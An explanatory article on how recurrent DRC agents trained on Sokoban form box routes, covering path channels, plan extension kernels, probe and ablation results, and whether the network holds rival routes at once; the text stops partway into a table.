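# Competing box routes inside recurrent networks that play Sokoban

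## The puzzle, the agent and the two possibilities

Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around walls until every target square holds a box. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, often use it to test planning because one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents are neural networks that learn to play it well without being given the rules or a procedure for searching through moves. Researchers can read the routes along which a trained agent will push its boxes from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. This lets them watch a route form and investigate whether the network holds several possible routes at once and prunes them or settles on one early and extends it, which the agent's moves alone do not reveal.

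Most of the evidence comes from two separately trained agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined their own agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later examined that same network filter by filter in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The two teams share one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and their conclusions do not fully agree.

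### The puzzle

At each step the player moves one square up, down, left or right. If a box is on the square ahead, the player pushes it one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond it is free. If a wall or another box is there, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The levels considered here have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight playing area, and any box may fill any target. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off one, earns 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for every step.

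Because the player can only push, a route for a box needs more than a line of free squares. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. To then push it down, the player has to walk from the left of the box to the square above it, which takes at least two moves and two more free squares. A corridor one square wide has no room for that walk, so a box that enters a bent corridor gets stuck at the bend.

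In one level that Bush and colleagues built by hand, a short route leads from a box at the upper left to the central target, down through a corridor and then right. But once the box is in the corridor, it stops the player from getting to its left to push it right, and from reaching another box and target at the lower left. The level is lost, even though the box is not stuck against a wall. A longer route that avoids the corridor solves the level. Another family of levels has a similar trap. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point at once but seals the corridor.

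So a route's length is a poor guide to its worth, and a route may fail because of something many squares from where it starts. Bush and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Joseph Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and the complete problems are the hardest in that class. The proof gives a reason to doubt that a simple rule of thumb covers every case, but it concerns boards of any size, so it does not make any particular 8×8 level intractable.

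The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated by program in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It has three grades. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator, and 900,000 of them form the training set for both agents. For the "medium" grade, the researchers trained a small DRC network, wiped its memory before every step, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the "hard" grade, they took a stronger network and kept 3,332 levels that it also failed to solve in ten attempts. The "hard" levels are therefore hard for a network of this kind, but they don't necessarily have long solutions, and some difficult levels remain in the unfiltered set.

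### The agent

A DRC agent begins with an encoder, a few layers that turn the picture of the board into 32 grids. Each grid, called a channel or feature map, has one number per square. The encoded board then goes to the network's core, three stacked recurrent layers that carry a state forward in time. These layers are ConvLSTMs, which combine an LSTM with convolution. An LSTM (long short-term memory) has a memory, called the cell state, and learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. A convolution slides a small filter, here three squares by three, over the board and applies the same weights at every position.

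In the version that Guez and colleagues wrote down, each layer updates its cell state *c* and its output *h* like this, separately for every square and channel:

$$c_{\text{new}} = f \cdot c_{\text{old}} + i \cdot j, \qquad h = o \cdot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The gate *f* sets how much of the old memory stays, *i* sets how much of the new content *j* goes in, and *o* sets how much of the memory the layer passes on. The layer computes all four by convolution from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. Its memory and output have 32 channels each.

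For every move in the game the three layers run three times over. One such pass is a tick, and one move is a step. The name DRC(D,N) records the number of layers and the number of ticks, so the agents in question are both DRC(3,3). If $x_t$ is the encoded board at step *t* and $s_t$ is the state of all three layers at the end of that step, the computation is

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = F(x_t,\, s_{t,n-1}) \ \text{ for } n = 1, 2, 3, \qquad s_t = s_{t,3}$$

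where *F* is one pass through the stack, with the same weights at every tick. The first tick of a step thus starts from whatever the last tick of the previous step left behind. A route that the network has laid down stays in place unless some later computation weakens it.

Padding at the edges keeps every channel the same size as the board, so each position in a channel corresponds to the same position on the board. This alignment makes it possible to read routes square by square. A 3×3 filter passes information only between neighbouring squares, so with three layers and three ticks, a signal can cross at most nine squares in one step. The network also has two shortcuts. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and each layer receives the averages and maxima of its own channels over the whole board. These averages and maxima carry information across the board immediately,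 but they don't record where anything is.

After the third tick, a small fully connected network turns the top layer's output into a score for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The design does not encode the rules of Sokoban. The game-playing program MuZero has a learned component that predicts what follows from a move and a hand-written tree search that uses those predictions. A DRC agent is called "model-free" because it has neither. If it does anything like looking ahead, it learned to do so in general-purpose layers by training on rewards.

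### What the agent's play had shown by 2019

Guez and colleagues, who introduced the architecture, took what they called a behaviourist approach. Instead of examining the network's inner workings, they listed three things a planning agent should be able to do: cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and make use of extra thinking time.

DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. A deep network without recurrence solved 96%, using about 53 million weights to the DRC's 2 million. When the researchers cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on training levels, while the one-layer, one-tick DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by only 3.5%. When the researchers made the agent sit still for up to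 ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels. They did not find this gain in a recurrent network without the board-shaped memory.

That last result is the most suggestive, but it does not distinguish between the two possibilities. More ticks would help both an agent that compares several routes and one that builds a single route but sometimes has to move before finishing it.

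### Two agents side by side

Both later teams kept the DRC(3,3) layout, the unfiltered training levels and the training algorithm of the 2019 work. Other details differ more than one might expect from the shared name.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid of symbols, seven possible contents per square | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square |
| Outer wall | none | ring of wall around the 8×8 playing area |
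| Moves | four directions, or stand still | four directions only |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training | 250 million steps | recipe of Guez and colleagues, who trained for up to 2 billion steps |

The Taufeeque team closely followed the 2019 training recipe. If they also ran it for its full length, their agent had about eight times as much training as the other agent.

The amount of training could affect how often an agent revises its routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked during training how many more levels their agent solved when it had eight extra steps to think. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it kept growing until about 200 million and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. They speculate that the network learns better heuristics for medium levels and so acts less short-sightedly without the extra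 steps. An agent trained for 250 million steps may therefore still be working out during play what a longer-trained one gets right at the first attempt. If so, it would revise its routes more often, even if both used the same mechanism.

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has no "stand still" move, so it can gain time only by walking about. Its penalty for each step is also ten times as large as the other agent's, if both papers report their penalties correctly. Any comparison of when the two agents commit to a route has to allow for both differences.

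### Two accounts of how a route forms

A level might have a wall between a box and its target, with a gap at each end of the wall. The route through the upper gap takes six pushes, and the one through the lower gap takes eight. A route works only if the player can get behind the box at each turn.

On the first account, which I will call *hold and prune*, the network represents both routes around the wall. In the early ticks, activity marks squares on both sides, and the two routes lengthen together for several ticks. Then one fades, and the agent follows the other. The total number of marked squares should rise and then fall. The discarded route should also be well developed before it fades, because the network can't include its bends in the comparison until the route reaches them.

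*Commit and extend* instead predicts that one direction out of the box becomes dominant within the first tick or so, while the squares on the other side of the wall stay blank. The single route then lengthens tick by tick. If it meets an obstacle, its last squares disappear, perhaps all the way back to the box, before a route through the other gap begins to grow. The number of marked squares should rise, fall when the first route fails, and rise again.

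Squares vanish on both accounts, so the sight of a route shrinking proves little. What separates them is whether the replacement was already there.

The real networks could fall between weighing two routes and committing to one from the start. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) report that in their agent, partial routes start from boxes and from targets, grow towards each other, and lose squares when they hit obstacles, while stronger segments suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Two directions might then compete on a single square for one tick before one wins, which wouldn't quite fit either description. How to classify such a case depends on three measurable things: how far the losing route had grown, how many ticks the two coexisted, and whether the winner won because of where it led or merely because it started stronger.

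The disagreement over whether these agents search is partly about definitions. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not do this. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent form plans, evaluate their consequences and act on them, and they describe what they saw as a parallel search from both ends. The rest of the disagreement concerns what the activations contain at a given tick.

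### Three things that "several at once" can mean

Both teams report that their agents consider more than one thing. The phrase covers three situations, which I keep apart by name throughout.

**Parallel routes** are routes for different boxes. Every solution needs four of them, and all four can end up in the finished plan (the full set of routes and player moves that the network represents at a given moment). In one level from Bush and colleagues, the routes for the two uppermost targets both grow backwards from those targets during the second tick. This shows that the network works on the whole board at once, as expected of convolutions. This parallel growth is equally compatible with both accounts, because each box may still have only one route.

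Parallel routes can conflict. In the first three ticks of another of their levels, the agent plans to push both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the leftmost target, the only one that the upper-left box can reach. In the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's route changes to a target at the top. The agent needs some way to settle such conflicts between boxes, but this doesn't require that either box ever had two routes.

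**Rival routes** are alternative routes for the same box that are present in the activations at the same tick. Only one of them can be carried out. The two accounts make opposite predictions in this case, and it is the hardest to observe. The usual tool, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations), assigns one direction to each square. It can show both rivals where they run over different squares, but it can show only one direction on the box's own square, where they diverge. A route that seems to be missing its first move may therefore be a real rival, or a fragment that grew back from the target and never reached the box.

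**Successive plans** replace one another over time. In the corridor level described earlier, the plan at the first tick takes the box down the corridor, and over the following ticks the longer route replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar change in their own agent, where the probe at first predicted that one box would go down and then right, and later predicted something else. They counted this as some evidence that the agent considers multiple plans, but reported no evidence that it represents them simultaneously. An agent that commits to one plan at a time, and drops each when it fails, would produce the same pattern.

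How often the plan is decoded also affects which of these possibilities we see. For the corridor level, Bush and colleagues decoded the plan at every tick of the first two steps. For three of their other four examples of a route replaced by a better one, they show it only once per step, after the third tick. If the old route and its rival coexisted only during the two ticks between pictures, the pictures would simply show one replacing the other.

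## Channels that store box routes directly

Many of the network's channels each represent a single direction, so together they can show two routes leaving the same box, which a probe can't do because it gives each square only one direction. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels in which a strong value on a square means that the player will push a box there in one fixed direction. They call these path channels, and anyone who knows each channel's direction can read a route from them without training a probe.

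A reader can trace a route by starting at the box's square, moving one square in the direction with the strongest value, and repeating. For example, strong values in a "right" channel on two neighbouring squares, followed by strong values in a "down" channel on the next two, give the route right, right, down, down. A longer route takes up more squares but no more channels. Each box channel represents a direction rather than a particular box, so a reader can identify a route's box only by tracing the route back to its start.

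The raw channels first need correcting for sign and position. Some use strongly negative values where others use positive ones, and in many the value for a square appears one square away, or occasionally two. In *Interpreting learned search*, a longer manuscript on the same work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how they found each displacement. They tried all 25 shifts of up to two squares along each axis, kept the one that best matched the channel to the board and the agent's later moves, and checked the result by eye.

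### The groups of channels

The network has 96 output channels, 32 in each of its three layers. The team inspected each channel, guessed its purpose and tested the guess.

| Group | Channels | What a strong value marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which the player will push a box from that square |
| Player movement | 10 | the direction in which the player will leave that square |
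| Combined | 29 | moves in two or more directions |
| Next move, local | 4 | the player's next move, on the player's square only |
| Next move, board-wide | 4 | the player's next move, on every square |
| Board contents | 8 | mostly targets, in some channels boxes or the player |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups are the path channels, 59 in all. The box-movement group has 20 channels, with three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The combined group is larger, so many path channels don't stand for a single direction. For example, one combined channel marks box pushes both down and to the left, so a strong value there doesn't show which of the two it is. Reading a route square by square depends on the box-movement channels.

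The box routes influence the agent's moves through the other groups of channels. One player-down channel copies a box-down channel shifted one square up, because the player has to stand above a box to push it down. The player channels also compute the player's path to the box. Four channels then pick out the next move at the player's square, and a pooling operation spreads it over the whole board, where the final fully connected network uses it as input.

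### Erasing the stored routes

If the path channels store routes, the agent should play worse without the information these channels have built up over earlier steps. To test this on medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored values of a group of channels with values from the same network run on the previous picture alone, starting from an empty memory. The replaced channels could contain whatever the network computes in one step, but nothing older.

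Erasing all 59 path channels in this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the team also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

The intact network solves 76.6% of medium levels. If the 57.6% drop is relative to that figure, as the paper's wording suggests, the agent still solves about a third of the levels when its path channels never contain more than about two steps' work. A route built in a few ticks is apparently enough for those levels, but on many others the agent depends on work carried forward for longer.

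The 10.5% loss also needs an explanation, because the network can read the board afresh from each picture. The authors suspect that some unlabelled channels act as rules of thumb that help to choose between moves, and that the network uses them more on difficult levels. They are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, described below.

A related experiment concerns where in a layer the route is kept. The cell state *c* might seem the natural store. Yet when the team replaced the cell state with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by only 21.3%. When they did the same to the output *h*, the agent solved no levels at all. Fixing the gate that controls how much old memory stays cost 2.7%. For most purposes, they concluded, one can treat the old memory's contribution as a constant $\mu$:

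$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

Here *i*, *j* and *o* are the gates introduced earlier. The layer recomputes them at every tick, partly from its own previous output, so a route persists mainly because the network writes it again each time. A new input that opposes the route can therefore weaken it within a tick.

### Redirecting the agent by editing a channel

The erasure test treats the channels as a block, so it can't confirm that a channel labelled "down" means down. To test the labels, the team took 10,000 moves from Boxoban levels and tried to make the agent choose a different move by changing channel values according to the labels.

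Editing the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, editing the player-movement channels in 53.2%, and editing both groups together in 88.1%. The paper attributes the low score for the player channels to their mattering only when the player is not pushing a box, which the experiment did not filter for. Edits to either group of next-move channels worked about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

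In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues had made similar edits with probes, shifting the activations until the probe's output changed. Their box-direction probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which the player will push the next box off it, or that no box will leave it. Their player-direction probe predicts the player's own moves in the same way. Edits with the box-direction probe redirected the agent in 82.5% of cases, and edits with the player-direction probe did so in 20.7%. These are best-case rates because the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without pushing the box into an obvious dead end. Averaged over all the edits, the box probe's success rate was 49.3%.

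Any alternative move also counts as a success in the 86.3%, so the fair comparison is with 82.5%. The difference is small, and the margins of error overlap (about ±2 points for the channels and ±2.5 for the probe). The channels' advantage is much clearer for the player's moves. Neither the 86.3% nor the 82.5% is the chance of sending a box in a direction chosen beforehand, which is not reported for the channels.

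According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes gathered their information from these same channels. A probe may also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route, which could weaken its edits by directing part of each edit to those channels, though the team did not test this explanation. Their probe was trained to predict the box's direction from 192 numbers per square, and nothing in its training separated the channels that drive the agent's moves from those that only reflect them. Two channels for downward pushes may be examples of the latter, since the team's notes mark them as possible "followers", which suggests that they copy a route held elsewhere.

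All these edits were meant to change the agent's next move, so they are good evidence that the box channels control where a box goes now, but weaker evidence that marks twenty pushes further along the route guide the agent in the same way. The evidence for those distant marks comes from prediction.

### Short-term and long-term channels

The team measured how well each channel's values separate squares where the move later happens from squares where it doesn't. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. The short-term box channels score above 95% for pushes within about the next 10 steps. The long-term channels cover pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead, and together the two sets stay above 95% up to 50 steps ahead. The team marks seven of the 20 box-movement channels as long-term: three for down, two for right, and one each for up and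 left.

The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, illustrate the division between short-term and long-term channels with a plan to go down and then right. The short-term channels predict the immediate moves very well, but the long-term channels don't. With only one set of channels, a square that the agent will use twice would need two contradictory marks.

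Box routes compete whenever two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the player must first push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. Before the first push, a short-term "right" channel is strong on the square, and so is a long-term "down" channel, often well in advance. The short-term "down" channels are still weak there.

The team traced how the second push reaches a short-term channel in the "right, then down" case. The long-term "down" channel feeds gate *o* of a short-term "down" channel throughout. Meanwhile, the short-term "right" channel sends a large negative input to gate *j* of that "down" channel, which keeps *j* close to zero. New content enters as the product of *i* and *j*, so almost none gets in during this time.

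After the first push, the next picture shows the player and the box in new positions. Encoder filters respond to those positions with the opposite sign to the route's marks, which deletes the completed move. The short-term "right" channel becomes inactive on the square, which removes its negative input to *j*. The "down" push then passes into the short-term channel as the next push due from that square.

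The researchers saw this handover in values averaged over many squares where one push followed another. After the first push, the long-term channels for down, left and right weaken as the short-term ones take over. The single long-term channel for up instead stays strong after the short-term ones become active.

The two directions marked on the square at once belong to different boxes, and the agent will carry out both, so they do not compete. The network's wiring partly reflects this difference, since directions inhibit each other in the short-term channels but not in the long-term ones. A push planned for later can therefore stay stored on the same square as a different push that is due now.

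This makes it harder to identify routes that are actually competing. When a square's short-term channel marks "right" and a long-term channel has a strong "down" value there, the "down" may be a later push or an alternative that the agent will never use. To tell which, one has to trace the marks back to a box and see whether a second box, or the same box on a later visit, is due to cross the square. The exemption from inhibition also means that a rejected route could remain in a long-term channel for some time.

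Some of the team's informal notes suggest that single channels mark alternative routes. One long-term channel in the combined group "seems to have alternate paths as well", and removing it made the agent's solutions slightly longer on some levels. The team described another channel as showing all possible paths to targets and probably doing search in the first steps. These notes are impressions from looking at the channels, and several are followed by question marks. The editing scores above cover whole groups, so they don't test the notes on individual channels.

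### Marks that never become pushes

The channels only partly match what the agent goes on to do. For each channel, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts its value on a square from 17 yes-or-no features. Five describe the current board, for example whether the square has a box or an empty target. The other 12 describe future box pushes, future player moves and the next move, each in four directions.

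The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 66.4% for the box-movement channels, 50.8% for the player channels, 48.0% for the combined channels and 40.2% for the unlabelled ones. Individual box-movement channels ranged from 36% to 86%. With only the five features of the current board, the box-movement average dropped to 20.8%, so most of the match comes from the agent's future moves. The full regression still accounts for less than half of the variation in a typical box-movement channel (0.664² ≈ 0.44).

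This is compatible with the scores above 95% for predicting pushes. Those scores depend only on whether squares with a coming push tend to have stronger values than the rest, while the correlation also drops when a mark's strength varies or a mark never leads to a push.

The paper gives three reasons to regard 66.4% as a lower bound. A route develops gradually, while the features are either on or off. The features also don't separate pushes due soon from pushes due much later, whereas the channels do. Finally, the channels represent alternatives that the agent later rejects, and these count as errors when compared with the moves it made.

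The third reason bears directly on whether the agent holds several routes at once, but the paper doesn't estimate how much of the mismatch it explains. It also fits both accounts of how a route forms, since a pruned rival and an abandoned first attempt would both leave marks that never become pushes. The regression compares each mark with what the agent eventually did and doesn't measure whether the two routes were present at the same tick.

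## How a route grows from the box and from the target

At the start of a level, the path channels hold no route, so the network has to build each one from a picture that shows only walls, boxes, targets and the player. Taufeeque and colleagues knew which direction most of the channels stand for, so they could work out much of this process from the network's weights. Filters acting on the picture mark a few squares next to boxes and targets, and filters between the path channels then extend those marks one square at a time. Negative values at walls, boxes and targets stop the growth.

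### The first marks

The encoder consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear function between them, so a single larger filter can do the same job. The team worked out that filter for the whole path from the picture to each gate. For gate *o* it is

$$W_o * e = A * x + b, \qquad A = W_o * W_{E_2} * W_{E_1}$$

where *x* is the picture, *e* the encoded board, $W_{E_1}$ and $W_{E_2}$ the encoder's two filters, $W_o$ the filter from the encoded board into the gate, and *b* a constant. Two 4×4 filters followed by a 3×3 filter combine into a 9×9 filter, which reaches four squares in every direction.

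In the first layer's box-movement channels, these filters raise the values of squares ahead of a box or the player in the channel's direction, and of squares behind a target. A "right" channel marks squares to the right of a box, where the box would go if the player pushed it right, and squares to the left of a target, where a box pushed right would come from. One "right" channel instead marks only the squares occupied by boxes and the player.

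A box can have marks in the channels for several directions from the first tick, before the network has computed whether any of those directions leads to a target. Rival routes for the same box can start from these marks. Every layer also receives the encoded board at every tick, so the network renews the marks for as long as the box stays where it is.

### Adding a square

Once a box has left a square marked "right", it will be on the next square along and will need a direction there. The filters that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels supply that direction. Write $p_d(s)$ for the strength of direction *d* on square *s*, and $s+d$ for the next square in that direction. In idealised form, the kernels do this:

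$$\text{forward: } p_d(s) \to p_{d'}(s+d), \qquad \text{backward: } p_{d'}(s) \to p_d(s-d)$$

The arrow means "strengthens". When $d'$ equals $d$, the route continues straight, and the kernel is a linear extension kernel. When they differ, the route turns, and the kernel is a turn extension kernel.

Forward kernels lengthen routes from boxes, and backward kernels lengthen them from targets. For example, if a square is marked "right", the forward linear kernel strengthens "right" on the square to its right, and the backward linear kernel strengthens "right" on the square to its left. The forward turn kernel can strengthen "down" on the square to the right, where the box will be after the push. The backward turn kernel can strengthen "down" on the square above the marked one, because a downward push from there would bring the box to the marked square.

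The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a route tends to run straight and turn only when it can't continue. On a 20×20 level that the team built, a route growing back from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. The upward continuation was much stronger, and the route followed it into a dead end. This preference is fixed in the weights, so the network applies it before anything further along the route can influence the choice.

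These patterns are clearest in averages over many kernels, and the formulas above describe what the kernels do together. Among the individual kernels that connect "down" channels to each other, many show the ideal pattern, but most are shifted or have one or two extra squares.

The kernels have been interpreted as part of a learned transition model, a rule for what position follows from a move. This rule covers where the box goes but not whether the player can get behind the box to push it, which Sokoban also requires. In the corridor level described earlier, and in others like it, the first route for a box in the agent that Bush and colleagues studied needed pushes that the player could not make. This is what one would expect if the agent's routes grew by a similar rule, but nobody has traced them to particular kernels in that agent, so the match is suggestive.

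### Where growth stops

Suppose a box must move four squares right to reach its target. The finished route has "right" marks on the box's square and the next three. If nothing stopped the kernels, the forward one would add another mark on the target, and the backward one would add a mark behind the box, where the player stands to push.

Taufeeque and colleagues separated the inputs to gate *o* of a "right" channel in a case like this. The extension kernels spilled over at both ends, but negative inputs from the encoder and from first-layer channels that mark targets cancelled this. Gate *o* also becomes strongly negative on wall squares, which keeps routes from growing through walls. These signals reflect fixed features of the board, so a stop can be in place before any route arrives. Negative values can also spread back along a route and erase it, which is a separate process from stopping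 it.

Growth has a second limit on boards larger than the 10×10 ones used in training. On a 40×40 level, the marks weakened as the route got longer, and the route didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the layers' outputs let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25, while the original failed on any larger than 15×15. The modified network also solved a 40×40 version of the junction level, which the original could solve at 20×20 but not at 30×30.

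The strength of these weights therefore affects how far a route can grow. The experiment is weaker evidence about the extension kernels in particular, because it also strengthened every other recurrent kernel, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. The scaling factor is uncertain too, because the paper's main text gives 1.4 for the 40×40 level, while its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 getting stuck in a loop on that level. Removing only the extension kernels and checking whether routes stop growing would be a more direct test.

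### How fast the ends move

Each growing end of a route can advance at most nine squares per step, or three per tick, because each of the step's nine convolutions moves a mark by only one square.

The paper's evidence for the actual speed comes from the 20×20 junction level. According to its appendix, the marks extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target "within the first four steps", which is probably a slip for "four ticks". The picture's caption dates it to tick 0 of step 1, which is the fourth tick because the paper counts steps and ticks from zero. Four ticks contain 12 convolutions, so ten squares would be close to the maximum speed. Four steps contain 36 convolutions, which would put the speed at about a fifth to a quarter of the maximum.

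On that reading, each end of the route advanced about two squares per tick. The kernels may have contributed less than this, since the encoder can mark squares up to four away at the start.

Speed also depends on how many layers have a channel for the route's direction, because a mark can move one square in each layer that has a suitable channel. This is one proposed reason why the network has several channels per direction. "Left" and "right" are listed as having box-movement channels in all three layers, while "up" has none in the middle layer and "down" has none in the top one. Unless the combined channels make up for the missing ones, vertical stretches of a route should grow by at most two squares per tick.

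If a route grows two squares per tick from each end, the box and the target, a 12-square route would be complete in three ticks, or one step, compared with six ticks from the box alone. Most of a route on an 8×8 board, and of any rival route, could therefore form between snapshots taken one step apart.

### Both ends, and several boxes, at once

Bush and colleagues used the box-direction probe on their own agent and saw routes grow from the box, the target, or both. In one level, a route extended forward from the central box to the lower-right target. In another, a route started at the lower-right target and extended back to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. In a third, the route from the bottom-right box extended forward until it joined a piece that had grown back from the top-right target.

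Routes for different boxes grow during the same ticks. In the level mentioned earlier, for example, two routes grew back from the uppermost targets together. Bush and colleagues point out that standard search algorithms instead extend one position at a time. In the other agent, all the boxes share the same path channels, so one set of kernels can extend all four routes at once.

If routes grow from boxes and targets, the same mechanism should handle additional boxes. Bush and colleagues found that their agent, trained only on levels with four boxes, also formed routes between boxes and targets in levels with five or six. It even did so in levels from which they had removed the player. These results fit that account and show that a box route can form without a player's path to support it. In some of these levels, though, the routes later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

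The paper gives five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth, all in levels that the researchers designed to make the plan easy to see. The examples show that the agent can build routes in these ways, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

### What a rising score can and cannot show

To measure growth over many levels, Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. At each tick they decoded the plan with the probes and compared it with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common answers equal weight, rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, both for the directions of box pushes and for the player's path.

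Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reported the same pattern in their agent, and its plan also became longer during thinking steps, in which the researchers show the agent the same position again and don't carry out its move. They measured the plan's length by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that start at boxes. A piece growing back from a target therefore isn't counted until it joins a chain from a box, when the measured length jumps by the length of the whole piece.

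The same paper also counts every square with a predicted push. On hard levels, the count grew by 2.03 squares per step while the agent was pacing (walking in a cycle without pushing a box), and by 1.37 in other steps at the same point in an episode. The F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during pacing and by 0.60 in the other steps. The count may grow more slowly in the other steps partly because the agent pushes boxes then, and each finished push removes a mark from the plan.

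The length and the score both increase, but the score alone doesn't reveal how the plan is improving. For a single class, such as "a box will leave this square", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of squares marked correctly, *FP* the number marked wrongly and *FN* the number that should have a mark but don't. Macro F1 averages this over the classes. Suppose a box will eventually travel over eight squares. A network that commits to one route and extends it might have half of that route in place after a few ticks. A network that holds rivals might have all of it, along with a complete second route of the same length.

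| State of the plan | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Missing marks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a single route | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Whole route and a whole rival | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Finished route only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both networks move from 0.67 to 1.00, the first by adding four squares and the second by removing eight. Scoring wrong marks and missing marks separately at each tick would distinguish them. Bush and colleagues report such figures for their probes, but over whole episodes. In the top layer, wrong and missing marks are about equally common for box pushes. For "right", 83% of the marks are correct, and the marks cover 83% of the squares that should have one. A mark in the wrong direction counts once as wrong and once as missing, which makes the two figures more similar. The averages also include many steps late in a level, long after the routes have formed.

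The growing number of marked squares is more informative. If the network only removed wrong squares from a plan that was already complete, the number would fall. An average increase of one or two squares per step means that the network adds more squares than it removes, but adding five and removing three would give the same average as adding two and removing none.

### The corridor test

The best evidence comes from a test in which Bush and colleagues varied the distance a path had to grow. They used levels in which pushing the near box onto the near target, at the entrance to a corridor, seals off another box and target at the far end. They made 80 levels for each corridor length of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares.

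The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels as the corridors got longer. It needed none for the shortest corridors, then one, two and three, which is about one more step for every four additional squares.

The plans decoded in the longest corridors show how the agent used that time. After the third tick, the player's planned path led straight into the near box, pushing it onto the target. Over the following steps, a path grew back from the box at the far end towards the mouth of the corridor. Once it reached the near target, the planned first move changed, and the player's path pushed the near box out of the way instead.

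In these levels, the agent used the extra ticks mainly to add missing squares to its plan. It also removed a wrong mark, but only after the growing path conflicted with it. If the agent had already had the whole path and only needed time to choose, the delay would probably not increase so regularly with the corridor's length.

The pace is about 1.3 squares per tick, slower than the growth on the 20×20 level. The comparison is loose because the two measurements come from different agents and different kinds of path. A 14-square corridor also has to bend to fit on an 8×8 board, and if this agent's turn kernels are as weak as the other agent's, the bends would slow the path's growth.

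The test has a more serious limitation for studying rival routes. The decoded path is the player's, and it leads to a different box from the one whose first push changes. Because the probe gives only one direction per square and there is only one picture per step, the pictures can't show whether the safer push for the near box was already present, more weakly, while the path from the far end was still growing.

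## Two routes for one box, and how one wins

Taufeeque and colleagues have drawn different conclusions about the same network. In the May 2025 version of their 2024 paper, they reported no evidence that it represents several plans at once, and no sign of a mechanism that compares plans by their value. In their 2025 work on the path channels, they show a level in which two routes for one box stay active together for several ticks before one suppresses the other.

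Rival routes can therefore coexist in this network, at least on that level. It is less clear why one wins. The network might compare the routes by where they lead, or one route might win only because its marks are stronger.

### Why the earlier analysis could have missed a rival

The 2024 conclusion relied heavily on the box-direction probe, which, unlike the path channels, cannot show two directions on the box's own square. The team also trained the probe to predict the pushes that the agent went on to make. A losing route never becomes a push, so any trace of it counted as an error in training, which made the probe less likely to reveal competing routes.

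The researchers also left the first five steps of every episode out of the probe's training data, because the plan is still forming then. In the level with two equal routes, one route has won on the box's square by the end of the second step. The probe still makes predictions for those early steps, but it wasn't trained on them.

The probe also took all three layers as input together. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of their agent, and they sometimes decoded a complete, correct plan from one layer while the plan in another contained mistakes. Some mistakes appeared briefly in a single layer of an otherwise correct plan, and the researchers suspect that these are variations the agent considers on the way to its final plan. If so, different layers can hold alternatives at the same tick, and a probe that combines the layers would output only one. But probe errors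 would look the same, and most of the mistakes concerned the player's path, not the boxes' routes.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box has two equally good routes to its target. The player can push it down and then right, or right and then down. The team added the values of one "down" channel and one "right" channel, both in the middle layer, and tracked the sum over time. They count from zero, so "step 0, tick 1" is the second tick overall.

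| Their label | Tick overall | What the channels show |
|---|---|---|
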